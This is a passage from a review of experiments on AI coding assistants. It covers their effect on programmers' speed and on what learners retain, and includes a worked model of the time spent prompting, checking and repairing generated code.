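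The payment scheme may have widened the difference. Participants earned $160 for finishing within half an hour, and the amount fell in steps to $20 for anything over 150 minutes. After 150 minutes they had no financial reason to hurry, and control participants who finished took longer than that on average. The four people who took more than 300 minutes were all in the control group, but Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without them.

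Afterwards, participants who had used Copilot estimated that it had made them 35% more productive. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also gave an average estimate of 35%. The users' estimates may therefore reflect a general impression of such tools as much as their own experience, which makes them weaker evidence that users underestimate Copilot. Using Copilot did seem to increase how much people valued it. Asked for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about its release, users gave an average of $27.25 and the control group $16.91.

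Michels and colleagues call the 55.8% figure, which came from a single task, the most repeated productivity number in the literature they reviewed. They note that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect. For example, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial among Google developers, estimated an effect of about 21%.

### Why the experiments disagree

The effect in the JavaScript experiment is much larger than the one Weber and colleagues report, although they write that their 65% gain matches its 56%. The two figures can't be compared directly because theirs is an increase in output per minute and the JavaScript figure is a reduction in time. Producing 65% more output per minute means spending about 39% less time on each requirement (1 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.61), while 55.8% less time means about 126% more output per minute (1 ÷ 0.442 ≈ 2.26).

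The next table puts the results on that scale. For the Copilot experiment in Python, it uses the recount that treats unfinished runs as taking 20 minutes, and for RealHumanEval it uses the GPT-3.5 result.

| Experiment | Tool | Help available without the tool | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PyCharm plugin | Web search | +0.5% | −12% to +12% |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Copilot | Intellisense, web search | −2% | −33% to +29% |
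| Weber and colleagues | Copilot or GPT-3 chat | Web search | about −39% per requirement | – |
| Mozannar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | None | −20% | −38% to −1% |
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot (JavaScript) | Web search | −56% | −89% to −21% |

The last four results conflict less than they appear to. Intervals are available for three of them, and all three include a true saving of 25% or 30%. The interval for the 2021 plugin, which had the weakest model, includes neither figure. We would expect this pattern if better models helped, but it does not prove that a single figure applies to such different tasks.

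Model strength cannot explain the largest contrast in the table, because both Copilot experiments tested early versions of the same tool, before its general release in June 2022. Both also allowed web search. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the large JavaScript gain to a constrained, well-defined task and contrasts it with work in large existing projects. That plausibly explains the difference from work in large projects, but the Python tasks were self-contained too.

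A more specific difference is where the instructions were. In the JavaScript experiment, the task description was a long comment in the file that participants had to complete, listing each error code and the exact format of a reply. Copilot bases its suggestions on the code and comments in the file, so participants began with a detailed request already written for them. In RealHumanEval, participants had to explain the problem to the assistant themselves. For the data tasks, they often had no instructions to copy, since most of these tasks showed only an example of the table before and after. A participant in the experiment by Weber and colleagues pointed out that ordinary work rarely comes with a description ready to copy.

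Time limits also affect the result. Without a limit, a participant who is completely stuck may add five hours to the group's total, but with a 20-minute limit the same person can be recorded as taking at most 20 minutes, or left out. The JavaScript experiment could therefore reveal large savings among slow participants that would not show up in a short session. But it seems to have counted breaks as working time, which makes its average less precise.

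Finally, studies differ in whether they credit partial work. Someone who solves four-fifths of a problem in 15 minutes gets credit for it if the researchers count requirements met, but gets none if they count completed tasks. An assistant that quickly produces most of a solution will do better on the first measure. This may partly explain why the experiment that counted requirements found a clear gain while RealHumanEval found no increase in completed tasks.

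### What the control group could use

RealHumanEval barred participants from using Google, Stack Overflow or any other outside resource, so its control group had only an editor and a button to run the code. The other experiments compared an assistant with web search, which already supplies many of the same answers. All else being equal, RealHumanEval should therefore have found the largest benefit from an assistant.

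It did not, so the control condition cannot be the main reason for the differences in the table. One explanation is that many of its problems needed no looking up. A search engine helps little with counting the odd and even digits in a number, but a programmer transforming a pandas table may badly need to look up the name of a command. The results by type of problem fit this explanation, with the largest saving on data tables and none on puzzles. The ban on searching would then have inflated the benefit mainly for the data tasks. The ban also applied to the AI groups, so they could not search for a solution when the assistant failed.

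Programmers who have a good assistant mostly use it instead of web search, even when both are available. In the experiment by Weber and colleagues, only four participants used the browser when they had Copilot, and two when they had the chat assistant. This switch saves time only if the assistant is quicker to use than web search and its answers need no more repair. Vaithilingam and colleagues suspect that Copilot was quicker to use but that its code needed more repair, because code from the web usually came with explanations and worked with minor changes.

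*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, describes a study in which 44 people used either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. Those using ChatGPT produced better solutions to algorithm and library problems, while those using Stack Overflow did better at debugging. Completion times did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

Fair control groups have since become harder to set up. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so people who only search the web may still get help from a language model. In *ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with ten participants on understanding and changing unfamiliar code, the researchers had to ban these summaries for the group without AI, but one participant still opened them by mistake twice. Weber and colleagues had already excluded people who opened ChatGPT in the browser when they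 were supposed to work without AI.

Some researchers now form the control group from people who rarely use AI. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, a study of 76 developers who had a 25-minute task in either Python or Java. Researchers attended every session, partly to stop the control group from using AI on their phones. Choosing the control group this way suits the paper's aim of describing how developers usually work. It would be a poor way to measure how much AI helps, because without random assignment the comparison is open to selection effects.

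A ban on AI keeps randomly assigned groups comparable, but regular users may have become slower at working without it. If so, the experiment measures the slowdown from losing a familiar tool as well as the benefit of having one. Both effects are real, but only the benefit applies to a programmer who has never used an assistant.

### Newer trials

More recent trials mostly favour AI, although few of them test short Python tasks against a control group without it. The closest match is a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, summarised in *Echoes of AI* (2025). About 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python, and those with an AI assistant were 42.3% faster on average. Less proficient Python users gained most. RealHumanEval's earlier finding that AI did not help with algorithmic problems may therefore have depended on its particular puzzles or tools.

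In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did three programming tasks, 29 of them with AI assistance. The students with AI scored an average of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for the others. Both groups took about four minutes on the first task, but on the third and hardest, the students with AI took 5.9 minutes and the others took 11.4. The students with AI also remembered less about their work afterwards.

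The early Copilot experiment had shown nearly the reverse. Results came quickly on the easy task, and all the failures were on the harder ones. Better models would explain the change, because they can take over the parts that would otherwise take longest, whereas a weak model can help only where the programmer needs little help. The comparison is only suggestive, since the participants and tasks were different.

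Web search alone also seems to compare less well with language models than it used to, at least for difficult work. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) compares people who could use a language model and web search with people who had only search. The tasks used SQL, a database query language, so the result does not transfer directly to Python. Participants with the model completed 32 of 43 tasks, 23 of them correctly (53% of all tasks). Those with only search completed 5 of 16, one of them correctly (6%). The search-only group was small, but the gap in correctness is far larger than any in the early Python experiments.

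*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compares coding agents with copilots, which need more direction from the programmer. Participants solved 60% of tasks correctly with an agent and 25% with a copilot. They spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time per task with the agent and 25.1 with the copilot. They completed some tasks, including both data analysis problems, only when using the agent.

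The samples were small, and given the standard errors, the true difference in correctness could be from about 6 to 64 percentage points. Even so, agents clearly did better than the older kind of tool in both respects. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much time an agent saves over working by hand. The 12.5 minutes also measures the user's effort, which can take much less time than the wait for a finished program. Users benefit from the whole reduction in effort if they have other work to do in the meantime, but may not finish any sooner if they watch the agent.

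## Beginners and programmers learning a new library

Most participants in the experiments so far already knew some Python and could often have written the code themselves. People new to Python or to one of its libraries may benefit more from these tools, but they may also learn less, because they would usually have learned by writing the code. A fair test has to measure how well they program with the tool and how well they program later without it.

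### Children learning Python with Codex

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17. None had written text-based code before, though most had used a system like Scratch, in which children build programs from visual blocks. The course took ten 90-minute online sessions. In the first session, everyone learned basic concepts in Scratch and took a multiple-choice test. The researchers then paired learners with similar scores and randomly chose one from each pair to have access to Codex.

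Over the next seven sessions, the learners worked through 45 tasks on topics from variables to loops and lists. In the first part of each task, they wrote a short program, and in the second, they changed a working program to do something slightly different. The Codex group could generate code only in the first part. Both groups had documentation written for beginners and feedback from instructors, who could not see which group a submission came from.

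Learners with Codex completed 91% of the tasks, compared with 79% for those without it. Their programs scored 1.8 times as high, and they spent 210 seconds on each, compared with 361 for the other group. Both groups also took tests without Codex or the documentation one day and one week after the training. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's averages and standard deviations.

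| Task | Codex group | Other group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: writing code, with Codex available | 80.1% | 44.4% | +35.7 (+26 to +46) |
| Training: changing code, without Codex | 66.2% | 58.4% | +7.8 (−4 to +20) |
| One day later: writing code | 61.3% | 62.9% | −1.6 (−16 to +13) |
| One day later: changing code | 59.7% | 59.3% | +0.4 (−15 to +16) |
| One week later: writing code | 59.1% | 49.8% | +9.3 (−7 to +25) |
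| One week later: changing code | 47.5% | 34.8% | +12.7 (−2 to +27) |

The first row mostly measures Codex's own performance. Codex solved 41 of the 45 tasks when given the task descriptions unchanged. About a third of the learners' requests were exact copies of the description, and learners submitted Codex's code unchanged in half of the tasks where they used it.

That advantage had disappeared by the next day. The paper concludes that Codex did not impede learning. This is slightly too strong, because the interval for writing code includes a loss of 16 points. But there is no sign of serious harm, and a week later the Codex group scored higher on both kinds of task, though the differences could be due to chance. Some of that lead may reflect persistence rather than memory, because the Codex group skipped 14% of the tasks on the later test, while learners who had trained without Codex skipped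 33%. The Codex group also said they were more eager to continue learning to program.

The experiment's design probably helped the Codex group to learn. After each program they could generate, they had to change one by hand, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that this practice may have taught them some of what they knew. The experiment supports using a code generator with compulsory practice, but provides little evidence about beginners who generate all their code.

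The tests also put the Codex group at a disadvantage by leaving out any topic that a learner had got less than halfway through in training. Lists were the last and hardest topic, and 23 of the 33 Codex learners finished the tasks on them, compared with 9 of the other 36. More of the Codex group therefore faced questions on lists, which would tend to lower its average.

### How beginners read suggestions

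In that experiment, Codex wrote code only when a learner asked for it, whereas an autocomplete assistant such as Copilot makes suggestions unasked, and a beginner has to judge each one. For *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), Prather, Reeves and colleagues watched 19 university students use Copilot for the first time in April 2022. The students were finishing an introductory course in C++, not Python, and had 30 minutes to write part of the game Minesweeper. The study had no control group, so it shows how beginners worked with Copilot but not whether it made them faster.

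Some students typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing the key to insert it, which saved them no typing. Prather and colleagues suspect that these students were wary of adding large amounts of code they had not written. Others accepted suggestions too readily. Thirteen of the 19 students at least once accepted a suggestion and then deleted it unchanged, which suggests that they had not read it properly first. Some went from one wrong suggestion to the next, adapting each and getting further from a solution.

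Most students tried to read every suggestion as it appeared, and long ones interrupted their thinking. One said they had "wasted time reading instead of thinking". A beginner may need a minute to see that a suggestion is useless, which an experienced programmer can often tell at a glance. Even so, 17 of the 19 said in interviews that Copilot would speed up their work. A few also learned something from it, such as how to use a two-dimensional array, which their course had not yet covered.

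### Experienced programmers, unfamiliar library

Programmers who know Python well are partly beginners again when they pick up a new library. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this using Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on one task while another waits, for example for a reply from a website. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week, had tried AI assistants and had never used Trio. Most were professional or freelance developers.

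The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to work with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o and 26 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and received written instructions with examples. The assistant could see the participant's code and could produce complete, correct answers to both tasks. The first task was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run, and the second was to fetch records and handle any that are missing. The researchers gave participants 35 minutes and told them to work as fast as they could. Participants then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

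The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes, about two minutes sooner than the control group, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). Those figures imply a 95% interval from about six and a half minutes faster to two and a half minutes slower, so a useful saving remains possible. The true saving is probably somewhat larger than two minutes, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI group did.

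On the 27-point quiz, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points. The paper reports a difference of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower in relative terms.

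The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group had more practice with errors. The typical control participant ran into three, and the typical AI user ran into one. Some were ordinary typing mistakes, but working through others taught the library's central idea. For example, a programmer who writes `trio.sleep(1)` without `await` in front gets a warning instead of a pause and has to work out why. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary the number of errors.

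In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI were clearly faster but scored lower on the quiz. Several people in the control group got stuck on ordinary Python, such as how to format a string or catch an error, and only 60% of the group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of those with AI. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study Trio rather than Python syntax, so they added hints about these points for the main experiment. The hints also removed the kind of problem on which an assistant most obviously saves time. The pilot may therefore be the better guide to speed for someone whose Python is rusty, although 20 people can give only a rough estimate.

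### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
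| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the control group. The higher-scoring group was also slightly faster, averaging just under 23 minutes compared with 24 for the lower-scoring group.

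The table doesn't show that anyone who asks for explanations will learn as much as they would without AI, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already partly understands asynchronous programming can ask a good question about it, while someone who is lost may only be able to paste in an error message. In that case, poor understanding led to the repeated requests for fixes rather than resulting from them. The groups are also very small, and Shen and Tamkin formed them after seeing how people worked. Anthropic states in its summary that this part of the analysis does not show cause and effect.

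In another experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 27 students built a small web game with a coding agent and then answered questions about the code. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the first group had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand (71% against 60%), so at least part of the gap may have existed already.

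A sound test would randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes one such trial outside programming. In it, 95 undergraduates reviewed construction-engineering material with an AI assistant and a structured prompting method, with the assistant alone, or with lecture slides only. On a later test without help, students who had used the prompting method scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, while those who had used the assistant alone scored 0.09 above it. This makes it more plausible that the way programmers use an assistant affects what they learn, though the idea still needs testing with code.

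### Remembering code and being able to change it

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students completed one missing function in each of three short programs, written in C rather than Python. Those who used ChatGPT scored higher on the tasks and finished the hardest one sooner than those who used Google with its AI features turned off. They then answered ten questions from memory, some about general concepts and some about the code they had submitted. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so both groups forgot at about the same rate and the gap arose during the work.

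When asked straight after the session to write down any line of their own code, 85% of the Google group did so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. People may remember less of what they have not worked out for themselves, or the Google group may have remembered more because it spent longer with the material (24 minutes, compared with 16 for the ChatGPT group). The experiment can't separate these explanations, but for a student deciding whether to use ChatGPT, the result is the same under both.

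Being unable to write or change code matters more than forgetting a line of it. Balepur and colleagues tested how well students understood their code and how well they could add to it later, though in web languages rather than Python. They randomly gave 54 students either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built a better first version in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code (d > 0.8). All the students then had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the chatbot group despite understanding less, apparently because they started from better code.

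These results help reconcile the different findings on learning. The children who had used Codex wrote and changed code about as well as the others the next day, and the web students could extend their own code. The clear losses were on questions about concepts, errors and remembered details. But the Codex group did no worse on multiple-choice questions either, so the division between writing code and answering questions is imperfect. That group had also spent seven sessions practising by hand, whereas the Trio learners had about half an hour with the library.

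### Whether less experienced people gain most

Several results on finished work support the common claim that less experienced people gain most from AI. Less experienced programmers benefited more in the 2022 JavaScript experiment, as did less proficient Python users in the ANZ Bank trial, and Shen and Tamkin cite a similar result from trials inside large companies. In the web experiment, students with stronger backgrounds built better games when they had only the chatbot, but with the agent nearly everyone scored highly and background made no clear difference.

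This pattern arises partly because weaker students have more room to improve. If an agent brings almost everyone to 90%, a student who would have scored 40% alone gains 50 points, while one who would have scored 80% gains ten. The weaker student need not be any better at using the agent. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that seniority did not reliably predict how fluently developers worked with AI, and it treats that fluency as a separate, learnable skill.

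The evidence on understanding points in the opposite direction from the usual claim. When Kazemitabaar and colleagues split the children by their Scratch scores, both halves wrote better programs while they had Codex. A week later, only the stronger half did significantly better than similar children who had trained without it. The researchers suggest that these learners already knew what a loop was and could use the generated code to see how to write one in Python. With only 16 to 18 children in each group, the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

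Long experience did not prevent lower scores among the Trio learners either, since the AI group had the lower average quiz score at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Only four had coded for less than about three years, too few to tell whether AI lowers beginners' scores more than others'.

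The effect of prior knowledge was clearest in the web experiment. Students who knew more at the start understood their code better afterwards, whichever tool they had used. The agent let weaker students hand in work as accurate as that of stronger ones, but they were less able to explain it, which a teacher or employer who judged only the finished program would have missed.

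## Where the time goes when code is requested in words

Most of the experiments so far timed whole tasks. Total time does little to explain why a tool helped or failed to help, because programmers can type less but spend the time they save wording requests, reading answers and repairing them. Several studies have recorded these steps separately.

### One request from start to finish

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot, 19 of them in Python. One participant had a table of correlations called `corr` and wanted to know which two columns of the data were most closely related. The participant typed a comment, "print the indices of the max value excluding 1 in corr", and waited. Copilot suggested a line that found the highest value in each row, not its position. The participant rejected it, changed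 the comment to "print the two features most correlated", and accepted this:

`maxcor = np.where(corr == np.amax(corr))`

This line returns the positions of the highest value in the correlation table. In an ordinary table that value is 1, because every column correlates perfectly with itself, so the line returns each column paired with itself. Unless the participant had already removed those pairs, the accepted code still needed fixing.

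The participant therefore worded the request twice, waited for and read two suggestions, and possibly made a correction, all for one line of Python. If the second suggestion had also failed, the participant could have given up and written the line by hand, and the time already spent would have been wasted.

### When asking is worth it

A simple model shows how these steps add up. Its numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a piece of code takes 10 minutes to write by hand, while asking a tool for it and reading the answer takes 3. A usable answer needs 1 more minute of repair, for a total of 4. An unusable answer costs another 3 minutes before the programmer gives up and spends 10 writing the code by hand, for a total of 16. If p is the chance of a usable answer, then:

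expected time = 4p + 16(1 − p) = 16 − 12p minutes

At p = 0.5 this comes to 10 minutes, the same as writing by hand. The table also shows what happens if the programmer keeps asking until an answer is usable, assuming each attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of success.

| Chance of a usable answer | Ask once, then write by hand | Keep asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.2 min | 13 min |
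| 0.5 | 10 min | 10 min |
| 0.6 | 8.8 min | 8 min |
| 1 | 4 min | 4 min |

At p = 0.4 the tool makes the job 12% slower, and at p = 0.6 it makes it 12% faster. An experiment that mixes tasks from both sides of the break-even point can therefore find an average effect near zero even if the tool changed how long most of the tasks took. Retrying after a bad answer adds to the time saved when p is above the break-even point and to the time lost when it is below. The chance of success probably drops after a bad answer, since the failure suggests that the request is hard or unclear. It therefore makes sense to give up sooner than the table implies.

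The break-even point depends on all four times:

break-even chance = (asking and reading + time lost on a bad answer) ÷ (hand-writing + time lost on a bad answer − repair)

With the numbers above, the break-even chance is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. For a job that takes 20 minutes by hand it would be 27%, and for a 5-minute job 86%. Asking would never be worthwhile for a job of less than 4 minutes. These comparisons keep the other times fixed, although longer answers usually take longer to read. If the programmer could spot a bad answer at once and lose no further time on it, the break-even chance for the original job would fall from 50% to about 33%.

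Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, published a similar model for Copilot that leaves out the extra time lost on a bad answer. They hoped to use it to decide which suggestions to show, but the times were hard to predict. Their best estimate of how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation. They instead predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion. In data from 535 programmers, this method could hide a quarter of all suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected. GitHub later built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

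### Wording the request

The 2021 PyCharm experiment is one of the few to check how clearly people word their requests. Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 50 requests after which a participant had inserted a snippet, and asked an expert with eight years of Python experience to write the code. The expert could do so for 20 requests from the wording alone, and for 34 with the participant's file open as well. Many of the others were only a few keywords, such as "defaultdict" or "csv writer". "Pandas to csv" was still too vague with the file open, because the participant hadn't yet created a table to save.

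Clear wording mattered for code generation. Participants chose a generated snippet for 12 of the 20 requests that the expert could implement as written, but for only 7 of the other 30. Fuller wording made little difference to search. The researchers judged that Bing had found a sufficient answer for 34 of 59 full-sentence requests, and for 36 when they cut the same requests down to short phrases without variable names, so someone used to a search engine had no reason to expect a few extra words to improve the results.

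The logs left out every request after which the participant chose nothing, and those may well have been worse, so 20 out of 50 is not an estimate of p. But all 50 requests led to a snippet that a participant thought worth inserting, so a vague request could still produce something useful.

Copilot used the surrounding code, which removed part of this problem, but its users still had to find the right words. Mozannar and colleagues counted 59 occasions on which a participant deliberately wrote a prompt, often rewording it several times. About 81% of these occasions ended with an accepted suggestion. Copilot also interrupted participants with 234 suggestions while they were still writing a prompt, and they accepted only 11% of these.

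### Reading and accepting

After each session, which lasted 12 minutes on average, each of the same 21 participants watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. The paper gives 34.3% for checking and editing suggestions combined and 51.5% for all Copilot-specific activities, so the approximate figures in the table come from subtraction.

| Activity | Share of session |
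|---|---|
| Checking suggestions | 22.4% |
| Editing accepted suggestions | about 12% |
| Writing prompts, or accepting code to check later | about 13% |
| Waiting for suggestions | 4.2% |
| Writing new code | 14.1% |
| Everything else, such as planning, testing and editing their own code | about 34% |

Participants spent more time checking Copilot's code than writing new code of their own, and every participant spent more than a fifth of the session on activities that exist only because of the tool. The study had no control condition, so it doesn't show whether Copilot slowed them down. Some of the checking may have replaced slower work such as searching Stack Overflow, and about half of the participants had never used Copilot before.

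Participants accepted 34% of suggestions, which is not an estimate of p either. They sometimes accepted code before judging it, because they wanted to see it with syntax highlighting or because Copilot was producing a longer piece line by line. They later edited 53% of the suggestions accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Average checking time for the suggestions accepted before judging was 3.3 seconds up to acceptance, but 15.2 seconds with later checks included. For suggestions they had checked first, later checks raised the average from 4 seconds to 7. A company that logs only the time until acceptance will therefore greatly underestimate how long its developers spend checking code.

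### Known work and unknown work

How long each step takes depends heavily on whether the programmer already knows what to write. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 people use Copilot in Python, Rust, Haskell or Java, and found two ways of working. In acceleration, programmers know the next step and let Copilot type it. In exploration, they are unsure how to proceed and use Copilot to find an approach or an unfamiliar command. In total, participants spent 249 minutes on exploration and 105 minutes on acceleration.

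People who were accelerating rarely asked for code. They typed, and when a suggestion appeared, they glanced at it for an expected function name or a familiar structure. This can save time even if most suggestions are useless. Suppose, again for illustration, that typing a line takes 20 seconds, glancing at a suggestion takes 2, repairing a usable one takes 1, and ignoring a bad one takes no extra time. Glancing then saves time on average if more than about 11% (2 ÷ 19) of suggestions are usable.

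The break-even chance rises to 53% if the programmer wants only the next line but spends 10 seconds reading a whole block. One participant complained of feeling compelled to read code that was no better than what they had been about to type. Three others had turned Copilot off before the study, after months of access, partly because the constant suggestions distracted them.

Exploration was slower than acceleration at every step. Participants wrote comments specifically for Copilot, and these made up 57% of their prompts in exploration, compared with 13% in acceleration. They opened a side panel with up to ten alternatives, compared them, read the code line by line and looked up documentation. Some deleted their comments afterwards, which took a little more time. They were also more willing to accept imperfect code and edit it, and one participant accepted a 40-line block because it was close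 enough to modify.

This effort can still be worthwhile, because the alternative, learning an unfamiliar library from its documentation, may take far longer than 10 minutes. The balance between the two modes will differ in ordinary work, since Barke and colleagues designed some of their tasks around unfamiliar libraries. Participants who used the language professionally or already knew Copilot spent more of their time accelerating.

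### Repairing an answer or giving up on it

In the 2021 experiment, participants changed an average of 5.2 tokens (single words, numbers or symbols) in each generated snippet and 13.2 in each retrieved one. A few heavily edited snippets account for much of these averages. The median was one token for generated code and zero for retrieved code, so participants left at least half of the retrieved snippets unchanged.

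The heavy edits mostly removed other people's examples. One Stack Overflow snippet had a printed table of birth years and weights and a command to average the weights. The participant deleted the table and kept one line, adapted to average car prices. Xu and colleagues did not get every edited snippet back, and participants may have made related changes elsewhere in the file, so the true amount of editing could be higher.

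Token counts also don't measure how long it takes to find the wrong token. A participant in the study by Barke and colleagues accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The fix was small, but the participant couldn't find the error, spent a long time adding code to fix an unrelated part of the program, and never finished the task. Another participant said that generated code was harder to debug than their own because they did not understand it as well.

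A bad answer can therefore waste much more than the 3 minutes assumed in the model, as it did for the Copilot users mentioned earlier who got stuck repairing faulty suggestions. If the loss were 10 minutes, the break-even chance would rise from 50% to 68%. Neither study of early Copilot reports the average time lost, so it is hard to say how close their participants came to breaking even.

Asking too often may also reduce the gain. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) studied professionals who used Copilot in controlled sessions at their firm. Moderate use of either suggestions or chat shortened tasks, while heavy use, or using both together, brought less benefit. This pattern fits the model, but it could also arise because people ask more when a task is already going badly.

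### What chat assistants and agents changed

Assistants can now read the project and agents can test their own code, so programmers have less to describe and repair and are more likely to get a usable answer. They can also start with a vague request and improve it later. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,579 sessions with Cursor and Copilot that developers had saved in public projects, 22% of them mainly in Python. Developers typically set out a task and then reacted to what came back, averaging six or seven messages per session. They pasted error messages instead of diagnosing the fault, asked how the code behaved instead of reading it, and asked the AI to check its own results. The logs don't show how long any of this took, so we can't tell from them whether a conversation is quicker than one careful request.

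In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), participants requesting whole programs spent an average of 1 minute 36 seconds on prompts for short tasks and 2 minutes 30 seconds on prompts for long ones. They paused for between a third and a half of that time, often to plan what the program should do. A programmer would have to do some of this thinking anyway, so not all of the time is added by writing prompts.

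Waiting seems to have grown as the tools took on longer jobs, although the measured shares are similar. It took 4.2% of the time with Copilot in 2022 and 4% in early 2025, when the AI evaluation organisation METR labelled 84 hours of screen recordings for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). When AI was allowed, developers in METR's study spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They also spent somewhat more time with nothing happening on screen.

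In March 2026, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen observed ten experienced developers using Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar JavaScript application (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2026). Based on the published group averages, the developers spent about 19% of their time watching the agent work. A developer who watches may learn something or catch a mistake early, so this time is not quite the same as waiting. The five who could best explain their work afterwards watched for 27% of the session on average, and the other five for 11%. With so few people, the difference may mean little. Developers can also do other work while the agent runs, including with a second agent, although this makes it harder to measure how long each task takes.

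By contrast, developers no longer have to read the code. None of the four groups into which Qiao and colleagues sorted the developers spent more than 8% of its time looking at source files. One developer's solution passed 112 of the 136 tests, well above the median of 66, but the developer couldn't explain it at all and admitted to not having really looked at any files. People who build websites entirely by chat can check their work even less carefully. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, recorded nine graduate students at work and found that they judged each new version quickly and in generic terms, such as "good" or "cute", if they judged it at all. The students often published sites with defects they had noticed.

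In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), about 80% of professional engineers said they spent less time writing code than before. Reviewing was the only activity on which they reported spending more time, and the increase was modest. They also reported less testing. These are impressions rather than measured times, but they suggest that developers have not put all the time they saved on writing code into checking it.

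*SWE-chat* (2026) found that 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the versions that users saved. The agent rewrote some of the rest itself, which required little from the user beyond waiting. Users also deleted some code, but they had to look at it or run it before deciding to delete it. METR's developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI outputs and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning them up.

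Agents add an approval step, since they often ask for permission before running a command or using a tool. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users and found that many approve these requests with little thought. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Quick approval keeps the step short but risks letting the agent do something unwanted.

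Developers can lose less time to a bad answer by asking for less at a time. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study of 19 Cursor users, some of whom gave the agent the whole task while others worked through it in parts. According to Tang and colleagues, working in steps often gave better results. A small request is also easier to check, but the developer has to make a new one for each part.

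### Why checking limits the saving

Even a perfect answer takes time to request and read. In the model above, the job would still take 4 minutes with a tool that was always right, or 3 if its code needed no repair, so the tool could make the job at most about three times as fast. Generating the code faster would not change this unless the tool also shortened the asking or the reading.

OpenAI's comparison of AI models with professionals in many kinds of work shows how much this can matter. The company announced that the models were roughly 100 times faster than the experts. The paper behind the announcement, *GDPval* (2025), also gives a stricter estimate, which adds the time an expert needs to review the result and, if it is worse than a human's, to do the job by hand. By that method, GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as the experts. This estimate is somewhat harsh, because a flawed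 result may need only a small repair and people's own work needs review too. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time alone would limit GPT-5 to 3.6 times an expert's speed even if it never made a mistake.

Better models should shorten checking, though perhaps less than their scores suggest. Lijo treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there. If finding an existing error takes 5 minutes on average, a careful worker should check for about 11.5 minutes less each time the model's error rate falls tenfold, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. Below some error rate, checking is no longer worth the time. That rate is about 0.85% in Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours.

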